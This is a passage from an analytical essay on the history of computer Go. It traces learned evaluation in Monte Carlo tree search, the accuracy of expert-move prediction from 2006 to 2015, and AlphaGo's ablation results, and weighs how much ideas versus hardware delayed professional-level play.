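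He tested both uses against GNU Go, with 170 games per setting on the small board and 192 on the full one:

| Board | Minutes per game | Patterns in rollouts | Progressive widening | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 1.5 | no | no | 38.2% |
| 9 by 9 | 1.5 | yes | no | 68.2% |
| 9 by 9 | 1.5 | yes | yes | 90.6% |
| 19 by 19 | 32 | no | no | 0.0% |
| 19 by 19 | 32 | yes | no | 0.0% |
| 19 by 19 | 32 | yes | yes | 37.5% |
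| 19 by 19 | 128 | yes | yes | 57.1% |

The original program lost all 192 of its full-board games, so its true winning rate was probably below 1.6%. Narrowing the search with learned patterns raised the rate to 37.5%, a gain of roughly 600 Elo points or more. Four times as much thinking time then added about 140 points. So at this stage a modest amount of learning helped far more than the next two doublings of computer speed. Part of the reason is that the original program was very weak on the full board, where it spread its simulations over hundreds of moves. A second improvement of the same kind might not have gained as much.

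*Crazy Stone*'s tournament results also improved. Game AI Forum's page on the program lists 2 points from 10 games on the full board at the 2006 Computer Olympiad, and 6 points from 7 games and a silver medal in 2007. Coulom credited the patterns, though some of the opponents were different in 2007.

### Learned values in MoGo

Coulom's patterns judged moves, as AlphaGo's policy network later did. In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007), Gelly and Silver tested a learned value function, the counterpart of AlphaGo's value network. David Silver later led the research on AlphaGo. Their function added up weights for local patterns of up to 3 by 3 points and converted the total into a probability of winning. They trained the weights by temporal-difference learning from self-play on the 9 by 9 board, and added the function to MoGo, then the strongest 9 by 9 program.

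Gelly and Silver first let the value function choose the moves in rollouts. Playing on its own, it beat MoGo's hand-written rollout policy in more than 90% of games. But in the search it did little better than random moves. With 5,000 simulations per move, MoGo won 48.6% of games against GNU Go's easiest level using the hand-written policy, 9.4% using the learned one and 8.9% using random moves. The learned policy was also slow, at 150 simulated games per second against 4,300. They suspected that it skewed the simulated games towards unlikely results.

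The second attempt was more successful. When MCTS adds a new position to its tree, it knows nothing about the moves available there. Gelly and Silver filled this gap by giving each new move the learned value as its starting average, along with an imaginary number of past simulations:

- N(a) starts at the number of simulations the learned value is worth, instead of zero.
- The average result of a starts at the learned value, and then changes with real results as usual.

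Counting the learned value as 50 simulations gave the best results. If the learned value gives a move a 60% chance of winning, the search begins as though the move had won 30 of 50 simulations. If the move then wins only 20 of its first 50 real simulations, its average falls to 50 out of 100. The learned value therefore guides the early search, and its influence fades as real simulations accumulate.

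Using learned position values as starting values in MoGo's search raised its winning rate against a harder level of GNU Go from 60% to 69% at 3,000 simulations per move, a gain of about 65 Elo points. Sharing statistics between related moves had already raised the rate from 24% to 60% in the same tests. That technique credits a move whenever it appears later in a simulation, and it needs no training. Gelly and Silver wrote that the learned values outperformed MoGo's hand-written ones as starting values. But their tables also show 69% for a version with the hand-written values, and that version earned MoGo's top rating on a server for Go programs. The experiment showed that learned position values could work inside MCTS, but it gave Go programmers little reason to think that they were the route to professional strength.

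*Seminal Ideas from 2007* (Ukhanova, 2017), a Google retrospective written when the 2007 paper won an award for lasting influence, presents the paper as one of the steps that led to AlphaGo. It also notes that MoGo beat a professional in an exhibition game on the small board. This account is fair as history, but because Silver co-wrote both the 2007 paper and the AlphaGo paper, it is easy to read more foresight into the 2007 result than its numbers justified.

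### A bonus that depends on the prediction

Progressive widening needs a fixed schedule for admitting moves, and starting values need a guess about how many simulations they are worth. Christopher Rosin used predictions more directly in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, a 2010 workshop paper published in a journal the following year. He returned to the gambler with several slot machines and supposed that the gambler has a tip about which machines are good. The tip gives each machine a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It may be wrong, so the gambler still has to explore.

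The value of the tip can be measured by its effect on regret, the amount a gambler loses compared with playing the best machine every time. With K machines and n plays, the standard method behind UCT keeps regret within a constant multiple of √(K n ln n) even in the worst case. Rosin's 2011 abstract gives a bound for his method, PUCB, of (1/M) × √(n ln n), where M is the weight on the best machine. Ignoring constant factors, the tip improves the bound when M is larger than 1/√K. For a Go position with 250 moves, this means giving the best move a probability of more than about 6%. A predictor can therefore help without ranking the best move first, but one that gives it almost no weight can greatly increase regret.

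Rosin named computer Go as a natural use. AlphaGo's search adapts his formula, with the policy network's probability P(a) as the tip:

bonus for move a = c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

As before, N counts all simulations from the position and N(a) those that tried move a. Suppose c = 1 and a move has had 10 of 100 simulations. If the policy network gives it a probability of 0.6, its bonus is 0.6 × √100 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.55, and the search will probably try it again soon. If the probability is 0.02, the bonus is about 0.02. Plain UCT would give the same bonus in both cases, because its bonus depends only on the counts.

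Another approach was to learn during the game. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2012), in *Temporal-difference search in computer Go*, argued that a simple formula can't judge every Go position accurately, but might do well enough on the positions that can still arise. Before each move, their program retrained its value function within seconds, using self-play games that started from the current position. They reported a "dramatic improvement" in position evaluation. AlphaGo's designers instead trained a network before play began, and made it large enough to cover the whole game.

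### Three ideas under one name

"The idea" behind AlphaGo combines at least three, and they did not arrive together.

Joining learned evaluation to search was the oldest of the main ideas behind AlphaGo. It had been published for backgammon by 1996 and for MCTS in Go by 2007, with learned evaluation of both moves and positions. A lack of this idea therefore can't explain the wait, at least after 2007.

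Programmers began using deep networks for learned evaluation much later. The networks in TD-Gammon and in the work of Schraudolph and colleagues had hidden layers but were tiny by later standards. In Go, the learned evaluations that programmers put into MCTS up to 2012 were mostly simple formulas, chosen for their speed. AlphaGo's 13-layer policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as the 2 microseconds its linear rollout policy took. A search that waited for such a network at every step would complete very few simulations. To avoid the wait, AlphaGo's CPUs keep searching with rough probabilities from a fast linear policy, and replace them with the network's probabilities when the GPUs have finished computing them. Deep networks that predicted expert moves appeared in print in 2014 and 2015, only a year or two before AlphaGo.

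The newest idea was a way to train the value network. Silver and colleagues first trained one on whole games from KGS, but it memorised them, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same final result, so 200 positions from one game amount to far fewer than 200 independent examples. They therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each. The errors were then almost equal, 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

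None of the earlier Go work described here used this procedure, which Silver and colleagues published only in 2016. Statisticians have always preferred independent examples, but getting them this way requires a policy good enough to make self-play results meaningful, and enough computing power to play 30 million games and use only one position from each. Researchers with small linear formulas had much less need of the procedure, because a formula with few weights can't memorise many games. Memorisation became a serious problem only once somebody trained a large network to judge positions.

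The argument that AlphaGo had to wait for new ideas therefore narrows to the claim that deep networks, and the means to train them to evaluate positions, arrived late. Even that claim is hard to separate from hardware, which limited the size of the networks researchers could test.

The idea had been published, but that doesn't show that anyone could have made it work. The modest results of 2007 also don't show whether a better learned evaluation would have succeeded then. Gelly and Silver gained 65 Elo points with sums of small patterns, on a small board, at 3,000 simulations per move. They expected learned knowledge to matter more on larger boards, and Coulom's full-board results suggest the same, but neither experiment tested a deep network.

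## Experiments on predicting expert moves, 2006 to 2015

Researchers can test a learned policy without playing any games by counting how often its top choice matches the move a strong player made in the same position. Between 2006 and 2015 the best published accuracy rose from 34% to 57%, with most of the rise in the last two years. The records of these experiments also list the data and processors used for each result, which help show what the early attempts lacked.

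### From stored patterns to deep networks

*Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2006), published the year MCTS appeared, described a program that predicted expert moves without a neural network. The program collected about 12 million patterns from 181,000 professional games. Each pattern was an exact arrangement of stones around a point where an expert had moved. The patterns came in 14 sizes, the largest covering the whole board. To predict a move, the program found the largest stored pattern that matched the surroundings of each legal move, then ranked the moves by the values of their patterns.

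It learned these values by treating every expert move as a contest that one pattern had won against all the others on the board. For each pattern it kept an average value μ and an uncertainty σ. A constant β allowed for the same pattern being worth more in some positions than in others. With two candidate moves, A and B, the model gives:

probability that the expert prefers A = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² + 2β²) )

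Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If A's average is higher by 1, and both uncertainties and β all equal 1, the probability is Φ(0.5), or 69%. After many games the uncertainties shrink towards zero, and the probability for the same difference in averages rises to 76%.

The program ranked the expert's move first in 34% of test positions and among its top ten in 76%. It was most accurate in the opening, where its patterns often matched the whole board and it could repeat standard sequences. Later in the game only small patterns matched, and its accuracy fell. Go players who tried it put its strength at 10 to 15 kyu. Coulom's patterns for Crazy Stone did about as well a year later, ranking the expert's move first in 34.9% of positions.

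Sutskever and Nair (2008), in *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried a two-layer neural network instead, with fifteen filters in the first layer and one in the second. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every point of the board, so the number of filters limits how many different shapes a layer can detect. The network correctly predicted 34.6% of expert moves, and a combination of several networks predicted 36.9%. These results gave Go programmers in 2008 little reason to prefer networks to patterns.

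Two groups published much larger networks in December 2014. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), from the University of Edinburgh, described a network with eight layers, most of which had 32 to 64 filters. It predicted 41.1% of moves in GoGoD, a collection of professional games, and 44.4% in games by strong amateurs on KGS. Because the same design scored differently on the two collections, small differences in accuracy between papers may not show that one network was better.

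*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a twelve-layer network, built at Google, that predicted 55.2% of the expert moves in KGS games. Aja Huang, a 6 dan amateur, took the same test and matched 52% of the moves, with a margin of error of about six points. Strong players often disagree about the best move, so nobody should expect a score near 100%.

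The policy network that Silver and colleagues trained for AlphaGo predicted 57.0% of expert moves correctly, but AlphaGo played its matches with a smaller version that scored 55.4%. Tian and Zhu at Facebook matched the higher figure with far fewer GPUs in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015).

| Work | Accuracy | Layers | Training games | Previous moves as input | Processors and training time |
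|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues, 2006 | 34% | no network | 181,000 professional | no | – |
| Coulom, 2007 | 34.9% | no network | 652 from KGS | yes | about an hour |
| Sutskever and Nair, 2008 | 34.6% | 2 | professional (GoGoD) | yes | – |
| Clark and Storkey, 2014 | 41.1% | 8 | about 81,000 professional (GoGoD) | no | 1 GPU, 4 days |
| Clark and Storkey, 2014 | 44.4% | 8 | about 86,000 from KGS | no | 1 GPU, 4 days |
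| Maddison and colleagues, 2014 | 55.2% | 12 | about 160,000 from KGS | yes | 50 GPUs |
| Tian and Zhu, 2015 | 57.1% | 12 | 145,000 from KGS | yes | 4 GPUs, six weeks or more |
| Silver and colleagues, 2016 | 57.0% | 13 | about 160,000 from KGS | yes | 50 GPUs, about 3 weeks |

The six-week figure for Facebook's network is an estimate. Tian and Zhu report that their networks played well after about two weeks of training, but needed hundreds of training rounds of five to six hours each to reach their highest accuracy.

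### How much the previous moves give away

Go players often answer close to the last move, so the next move is much easier to predict if a program is given the location of the last one. The accuracy of Sutskever and Nair's network fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without this information. Clark and Storkey deliberately left it out. They argued that the best move hardly ever depends on how a position arose, and that a network might learn to play near the last stone instead of judging the board.

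Among networks that were not given previous moves as input, accuracy on professional games rose from 21.8% in 2008 to 41.1% in 2014. Tests of AlphaGo's network suggest that the gap between the two papers of December 2014 is smaller than it looks. Silver and colleagues varied the number of filters and the number of input planes, which are 19 by 19 grids that each describe one aspect of the position, such as which points hold a black stone. They then played each variant against the match version, once with the networks choosing moves alone and once inside AlphaGo's search.

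| Filters per layer | Input planes | Accuracy | Wins without search | Wins with search | Time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 4 | 47.6% | 25% | 15% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 | 12 | 54.7% | 30% | 34% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 | 20 | 54.7% | 38% | 40% | 4.8 ms |
| 192 (match version) | 48 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 128 | 48 | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 256 | 48 | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
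| 256, average of 8 board orientations | 48 | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

With four planes, the input is little more than the positions of the stones. The next eight planes show how recently each stone was played, and adding them raises accuracy by 7.1 points. Doubling the number of filters from 128 to 256 adds only 1.3 points. Without the move history, AlphaGo's network was only about three points more accurate than the Edinburgh network, which was trained on a single graphics card. The comparison is rough, because the Edinburgh network had some extra information about liberties and used a different selection of KGS games. Still, most of the apparent eleven-point lead of Google's 2014 network probably came from information about previous moves rather than from its 50 GPUs.

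### What accuracy was worth in play

A network can also play Go by itself if it always chooses the move it considers most likely. Maddison and colleagues tested networks of several sizes this way against GNU Go, the older program that Coulom had used as an opponent:

| Layers | Filters per layer | Accuracy | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
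| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

The largest network did less well against programs that used MCTS. Against Pachi, a free program ranked 2 dan on KGS, it won 47% of games when Pachi played 10,000 rollouts per move, and 11% when Pachi played 100,000. Good predictions could thus replace a modest search but not a thorough one. Combined with a search of 100,000 rollouts per move, the network beat the version without search in 87% of games.

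Within one family of networks, higher accuracy meant stronger play, but this didn't hold across different designs. Clark and Storkey's smaller test network predicted 36.8% of professional moves and beat GNU Go in about 70% of games. Aya, an MCTS program whose move predictor reached 38.8% on KGS games, beat GNU Go in only 6% when it played by prediction alone. Clark and Storkey thought their network played well partly because it couldn't rely on the previous move. Results from AlphaGo's variants partly support this explanation, since adding input planes for liberties didn't improve accuracy but raised the network's win rate without search from 30% to 38%.

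A network's speed also matters. Silver and colleagues reported that small improvements in accuracy led to large improvements in playing strength, but this held when the more accurate network was no slower. The network with 256 filters took two and a half times as long to run as the one with 128, and it did hardly any better when used in the search. The most accurate version had to evaluate each position in eight orientations, and it won only 5% of its games with search.

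DeepMind also trained a copy of the policy network to win games rather than predict moves. After a day of self-play on 50 GPUs, the copy, playing without search, won more than 80% of games against the original and 85% against Pachi running 100,000 rollouts. However, the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players choose from a wide range of promising moves, whereas the retrained network concentrates on a single one.

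### Darkforest

Facebook's program darkforest, which Tian and Zhu described in a paper, shows how far accurate move prediction could go with a fairly simple search. Its network learned to predict the next three moves instead of one. Training networks to predict two or three moves did little for their accuracy on the next move, but it raised their win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points. The best version reached 3 dan on KGS without any search, and won 73% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 rollouts.

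Tian and Zhu then added MCTS:

1. Whenever the search reached a new position, it waited for the network to evaluate it.
2. It kept only the network's three favourite moves, or five from move 140 onwards, and discarded the rest.
3. UCT chose among the remaining moves. The network's probabilities had no further influence, whereas in AlphaGo they also set the size of each move's bonus.
4. Rollouts with mostly hand-written rules estimated who was winning, since darkforest had no value network.

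Using 5,000 rollouts per move, this program won all 250 of its games against Pachi, which used 10,000. On KGS it used 75,000 rollouts and 44 GPUs, took 13 seconds per move and held a stable 5 dan rank. It won one game and lost one against a Korean 6 dan professional who gave it a four-stone handicap. In the KGS tournament of January 2016, a version with 64 GPUs finished third behind Zen and DolBaram. Tian and Zhu blamed a bug in its time management for a loss to Zen that kept it out of first place.

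Darkforest predicted moves as accurately as AlphaGo and ran on dozens of GPUs, but it only reached the rank that Zen had held in 2012. So adding a deep policy network to an ordinary tree search was not enough to beat professionals. This doesn't prove that the missing part was a value network, because the search also had weaknesses. Darkforest considered only three to five moves in a position, so it could leave out the one that saved a group and never recover it, whereas Crazy Stone could recover such a move by gradually widening its search. Darkforest was also new, while Zen's developers had had years to tune their program.

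### Were there enough game records?

A shortage of human games probably did not delay accurate move prediction. Stern and colleagues already had 181,000 professional games in 2006, with about 45 million moves. AlphaGo's policy network learned from fewer, about 160,000 games with 29.4 million positions. Coulom trained on some KGS games in 2007, and by 2012 anyone could download KGS games in bulk from u-go.net. Nearly all of the roughly 145,000 KGS games used to train Facebook's network date from before 2013.

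Pattern methods also gained little from extra games. *Comparison of Bayesian Move Prediction Systems for Computer Go* (Wistuba, Schaefers and Platzner, 2012) tested several of them on the same KGS records. A version of Stern's method predicted 36.4% of moves after training on 5,000 games, 37.4% after 10,000 and 38.0% after 20,000. Each doubling added a point or less, and at that rate even a million games would have left it far below 55%.

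The deep networks of 2014 needed more capacity before they needed more games, since they hardly memorised their training examples. The Edinburgh network predicted 45.2% of moves correctly on its KGS training positions and 44.4% on new ones, and the gap for Google's ten-layer network was half a percentage point.

The exception was AlphaGo's value network, which needed self-play games, and later programs did without human games altogether.

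### What changed between 2008 and 2014

New training methods seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Many deep networks of this period used rectifiers, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Older networks often used a smooth curve called tanh, which squeezes every input into the range from −1 to 1. Clark and Storkey's informal impression was that rectifiers were only slightly more effective, though the choice may matter more in networks of twelve or thirteen layers. Both Clark and Storkey and Tian and Zhu trained with ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Google's groups used a version that spread the work over 50 GPUs.

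Network size mattered much more. The smallest network in Maddison's experiments, with three layers of 16 filters, was trained with the data, processors and methods of 2014 but predicted only 37.5% of expert moves. That is close to the 34.6% reached in 2008, and because the two tests used different games, the small difference may not be meaningful. Widening the layers to 128 filters raised accuracy to 48.0%, and going from three layers to twelve added another seven points.

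Larger networks need more computation. Each filter takes input from every filter in the layer below, so giving two adjacent layers eight times as many filters each means 64 times as much arithmetic between them. Clark and Storkey wrote that running time was their main limit, and that a larger network was more accurate in almost every case they tried.

Beyond this point, the experiments cannot separate the effect of hardware from the effect of ideas. A researcher in 2008 needed both a machine that could train a large network and a reason to believe that training one was worthwhile. Training a wide three-layer network on 2008 processors would have tested the two separately, but nobody in these experiments did so.

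If, for illustration, the GPUs of 2008 were ten times slower for this work, the Edinburgh network would have needed 40 days on one card, provided it fitted in the card's memory. A university group could have managed that. AlphaGo's policy network would have needed 50 cards for about seven months. Slow chips were therefore a much smaller obstacle to reaching 44% accuracy without previous moves as input than to training a network of AlphaGo's size.

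Maddison and colleagues cite results in image recognition as a sign that large, deep convolutional networks might also do well at Go, even though many researchers had previously concluded that no program could learn to evaluate Go positions or moves well. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton showed that such a network could classify photographs far better than earlier systems. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, and by 2014 still deeper networks had cut this to 7.0%.

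Sutskever worked on the small Go network of 2008, the image network of 2012, Google's Go network of 2014 and AlphaGo. He had applied convolutional networks to Go six years before they worked well. The image result, which depended on GPUs, added evidence that much larger convolutional networks were worth building.

The Edinburgh and Google groups independently arrived at similar designs, which suggests that the advance came from something available to both rather than from a discovery inside DeepMind. But the image result was already two years old, and the game records already existed. The Edinburgh network needed one graphics card and four days of training, so somebody could probably have built it in 2013.

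## What happened when parts of AlphaGo were removed

Darkforest's policy network predicted expert moves as well as AlphaGo's, but the program played well below professional level. AlphaGo also had a value network and a search that never ruled out a move completely. Silver and colleagues used an ablation, which removes part of a system and tests how much worse the rest performs, to measure what each part contributed. They switched off the policy network, the value network and the rollouts, separately and in pairs, and entered the reduced programs in a tournament with the best existing Go programs. If AlphaGo owed its strength to deep networks, the version without them should have played no better than its predecessors.

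### Training the networks

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in four steps:

1. Imitation: the policy network learned to predict human moves from 29.4 million positions, taken from KGS games between players of 6 to 9 dan. The team kept a million of these positions for testing.
2. Fast policy: a simple formula based on small local patterns learned from 8 million positions on another server, Tygem. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but one processor thread could play about 1,000 rollouts a second with it.
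3. Self-play: a copy of the policy network played 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million in all, against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponent kept it from specialising in beating its latest version.
4. Value network: the improved copy helped to produce 30 million new games, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each.

Imitation and self-play adjust the network's weights in nearly the same way:

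imitation: change in weights = α × ∇ log p(human's move)

self-play: change in weights = α × z × ∇ log p(move played)

Here p is the probability that the network gives the move, ∇ log p is the change in the weights that would raise p fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The result z is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if they lost. Every move the winner made therefore becomes more likely, even the bad ones. Over many games the errors tend to cancel out, because good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses. Once DeepMind had a value network, it ran this training again, subtracting the value network's forecast from z. A win from a position that was already winning then changed the weights very little. Subtracting the forecast improved performance slightly.

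The value network was trained on 30 million games, with one position taken from each. For each game, the program drew a random number U between 1 and 450. The imitation network played the first U − 1 moves, the next move was completely random, and the self-play network played both sides from there to the end. The value network learned to predict the winner from the position just after the random move. That move and the imitation network, which was less predictable than the self-play network, made the positions more varied. Because one policy played all the remaining moves, the result was a fair sample of how the position turned out under that policy.

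### Choosing a move

During a game, each simulation starts from the current position and keeps taking the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of move a so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The rest is the bonus adapted from Rosin's formula, where P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move. AlphaGo used c = 5 against Fan Hui.

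Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position. Move A has a probability of 0.40, 70 simulations and an average of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.28 = 0.38. Move B has a probability of 0.05, five simulations and an average of 0.05, so its score is 0.05 + 0.42 = 0.47. The search tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.05, its score drops below A's after two more simulations, and the search goes back to A.

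At the edge of the stored tree, AlphaGo judges the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a rollout with the fast policy gives a result z. A setting called λ determines the mixture:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

AlphaGo used λ = 0.5, which gives the value network and the rollout equal weight. If the value network estimates 0.4, equivalent to a 70% chance of winning, and the rollout ends in a loss, then V = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. A single rollout is very noisy, but Q averages over many of them. Setting λ to 1 switches off the value network, and setting it to 0 switches off the rollouts.

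A few details kept the slow networks from holding up the search. A new position entered the tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it, so the policy network spent little time on moves that the search soon abandoned. Forty search threads ran in parallel, and each unfinished simulation temporarily counted as three losses, which steered the other threads towards different moves. AlphaGo used neither progressive widening nor shared statistics between related moves, two techniques that had greatly improved Crazy Stone and MoGo. Silver and colleagues found that the shared statistics gave no additional benefit once a policy network guided the search.

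### Ratings of the reduced programs

All the versions in the ablation ran on the same type of machine, with 48 CPUs and up to 8 GPUs, and had five seconds per move. To turn a difference of d Elo points into an expected winning rate, the formula is:

expected winning rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 230, the formula gives 79%, as Silver and colleagues state. (The version printed in their paper has e in place of 10, which would give 64%.) The table's expected column shows what the formula gives for each version's rating and Crazy Stone's, and the actual column shows the results of their games, with 95% confidence intervals.

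| Version | Elo | Expected wins against Crazy Stone | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2890 | 99.6% | 100% (97–100) |
| No value network | 2416 | 94% | 98% (94–99) |
| No rollouts | 2177 | 81% | 74% (66–81) |
| No policy network | 2077 | 70% | 80% (70–87) |
| *Crazy Stone* | 1929 | – | – |
| *Zen* | 1888 | – | – |
| Search with value network only | 1655 | 17% | 36% (16–61) |
| Policy network without search | 1517 | 9% | 8% (5–14) |
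| Search with rollouts only | 1457 | 6% | 5% (3–7) |

Without either network, AlphaGo was far weaker than Crazy Stone and Zen, although it ran on more processors than they did. It was still somewhat stronger than Pachi, which was rated 1298. The idea explanation predicts this result, which shows that DeepMind had not simply built a better program of the old kind and run it on a bigger machine.

Even the version with only rollouts used learning. Its rollouts used the fast policy trained on human games, and its tree search used the same policy with some extra patterns. The version labelled "no policy network" also used this simple formula to suggest moves. The ablation therefore compares deep networks with the kind of learned patterns Coulom used in 2007, so it can't measure the value of learning itself.

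The contributions follow from subtraction, starting from search with rollouts only:

- adding the policy network: 2416 − 1457 = 959 points
- adding the value network: 2077 − 1457 = 620 points
- adding both: 2890 − 1457 = 1,433 points

These gains correspond to winning rates of 99.6%, 97% and 99.97% against the version with rollouts only. The separate gains add up to 1,579 points, 146 more than the two networks achieved together, so their benefits overlap a little. Both networks make the search more efficient, and each fixes some of the same problems as the other.

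The numbers are different when measured by removing one part at a time from the complete program. Removing the policy network lowered its rating by 813 points, compared with 713 for the rollouts and 474 for the value network. Rollouts added 713 points to a program with both networks, but only 422 to one with the value network alone. A part's contribution therefore depends on what else is in the program, so no part accounts for a fixed percentage of AlphaGo's strength. The policy network still contributed more than the value network by either measure.

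Monte Carlo tree search, first published nine years earlier, mattered about as much as the policy network. When the policy network chose moves alone, AlphaGo's rating was 1517, which is amateur level. Putting the same network into a search with rollouts raised the rating by 899 points, to 2416.

Silver and colleagues explain that rollouts still helped a program with a good value network because the two make different errors. A rollout scores the final position exactly but reaches that position through weak play. The value network only approximates the result, but for a game between much stronger players. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as the average of 100 rollouts played by the self-play policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. That ratio is about what one would expect if each rollout lasted 150 moves and a network chose every move.

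### AlphaGo without a value network

The version with a policy network and rollouts, but no value network, beat every rival program. It won 98% of its games against both Crazy Stone and Zen. The policy network was the part that other people could have built first. Google's network of December 2014 predicted moves almost as accurately as the one AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, and the paper describing it was public. Anyone with enough graphics processors could have set out in early 2015 to build the strongest Go program without any new idea about evaluating positions.

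It is less clear whether that program would have beaten a professional. Silver and colleagues anchored their scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2908. On that scale, the complete single-machine version was about even with him, while the version without a value network was 492 points below him and should have won about 6% of games against him. This comparison depends on very little data, since Fan played only ten games, all against the distributed version of AlphaGo. He lost all five formal games and won two of the five informal ones, which had shorter time limits.

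The handicap record instead suggests that AlphaGo without its value network would have been ahead of Fan. On Wedd's scale, the best other programs were about 1⅙ ranks, or roughly 270 points, below Fan in early 2015. AlphaGo without its value network was 487 points above Crazy Stone. The two estimates differ by about 700 points. Ratings from games between programs apparently exaggerate differences when people are included in the comparison, and nobody tested the reduced versions against a person.

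Games in which the rivals received four handicap stones give another measure of what the parts were worth:

| Version | Wins against Crazy Stone with four stones | Wins against Zen with four stones |
|---|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 77% | 86% |
| No value network | 53% | 67% |
| No rollouts | 12% | 25% |
| No policy network | 15% | 14% |

When the results are converted to Elo points, removing the value network weakened AlphaGo by about 190 points against either opponent. That is less than one KGS rank and less than half of the 474-point drop in the overall ratings. Removing the rollouts or the policy network weakened it by between 500 and 630 points. The margins of error are wide, but the results against the two opponents agree well. One possible explanation for the value network's larger effect in the overall ratings is that the complete program was especially good at beating weaker copies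 of itself, because they evaluate moves in the same way and make mistakes it can exploit. That would inflate the value network's contribution in those ratings.

Handicap games may also understate the value network's contribution, because the network was trained on self-play games that began on an empty board with the normal 7.5 points of komi for White. Its training would have included few positions like those where one side starts with four extra stones. The policy network's training was better suited to handicap games, which made up 35.4% of the human games it learned from.

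Darkforest, which also combined a policy network with rollouts, is the closest thing to a test of AlphaGo without its value network against people. It only split two games with a professional who gave it a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo's search didn't discard moves as darkforest's did, so AlphaGo without a value network would have done better, but it would have had to be several stones stronger than darkforest to win on even terms. The value network was probably necessary for the 5–0 result against Fan in October 2015, though a version without it might have won some of the games.

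### The policy network without search

AlphaGo without search is the policy network alone, which was 412 points below Crazy Stone and won 8% of their games. This contradicts Brundage's claim, in his essay before the Lee Sedol match, that "even without MCTS, AlphaGo outperformed all existing systems with MCTS", which he called one of the most interesting findings. The version that did outperform every other program was AlphaGo without rollouts, which still searched a tree and used the value network to judge the positions it reached.

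The mistake is easy to make, since Monte Carlo search is named for its rollouts. The paper's abstract may have contributed too, because in it Silver and colleagues write that the networks, without any lookahead, play "at the level of state-of-the-art" MCTS programs. This is fair if it refers to Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which the policy network beat in 55% of games. It isn't true of Crazy Stone, a commercial program over 600 points stronger than Pachi.

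The policy network won all its games against Zen, although its Elo rating implies that it should have won about 11% of them. The confidence interval of 65% to 100% corresponds to only about nine games, but nine wins in a row would be practically impossible at 11% per game. Zen may have had a weakness against this opponent, or something may have gone wrong with it in those games. Elo ratings assume that strength is a single number, so they can't represent a program that loses badly to Crazy Stone and beats Zen every time.

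AlphaGo without a value network was rated 239 points above AlphaGo without rollouts, which implies that it should win 80% of their games. In direct games it won only 61%, with a confidence interval from 52% to 69%. The version without a value network was probably stronger, but how much stronger isn't well established.

### What self-play contributed

AlphaGo's search used the imitation network rather than the self-play network, so self-play affected the finished program only through the value network's training data. On the tournament's scale, self-play could therefore have contributed at most the 474 points that AlphaGo lost when the value network was removed.

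Self-play also improved the policy network less than some descriptions suggest. Dean says the imitation network won 11% of games against Pachi, compared with 85% after self-play, which would be a gain of over 660 Elo points. But the 11% is from Google's earlier 2014 network. AlphaGo's own imitation network won 55%, against a Pachi that ran four times as many simulations. The gain from 55% to 85% is about 270 points, which is consistent with the self-play network winning just over 80% of games against the imitation network.

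The case that the value network needed self-play data depends on memorisation. The network's error on new positions was 0.37 after training on whole human games and 0.234 after training on self-play data. Memorisation almost disappeared with the self-play data, even though the network trained on each position about 50 times, counting rotations and reflections.

To interpret these numbers, it helps to know how large the error of a useless network would be. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, rebuilt AlphaGo's training procedure at a university in Taiwan and calculated the error as half the squared difference between the estimate and the result:

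error = ½ × (z − v)²

If AlphaGo's figures follow the same convention, a network that rates every position as even would have an error of 0.5. An error of 0.37 on new games would then be not much better than that, and 0.234 would be less than half of it.

But the two test errors come from different games. The 0.37 is for human games and the 0.234 is for self-play games, which may be easier to predict. The self-play positions could come from any stage up to move 450, including many where little was left to decide, whereas human players often resign earlier. The university group trained a value network of AlphaGo's type on 30 million self-play games and tested it on human games from KGS. Its average error was 0.354, only slightly better than the 0.37 of AlphaGo's network that had memorised its training games. The comparison is rough, since a different group trained the network and averaged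 the error equally over all stages of the game. Still, it suggests that self-play data improved the network's judgement much less than the drop from 0.37 to 0.234 implies.

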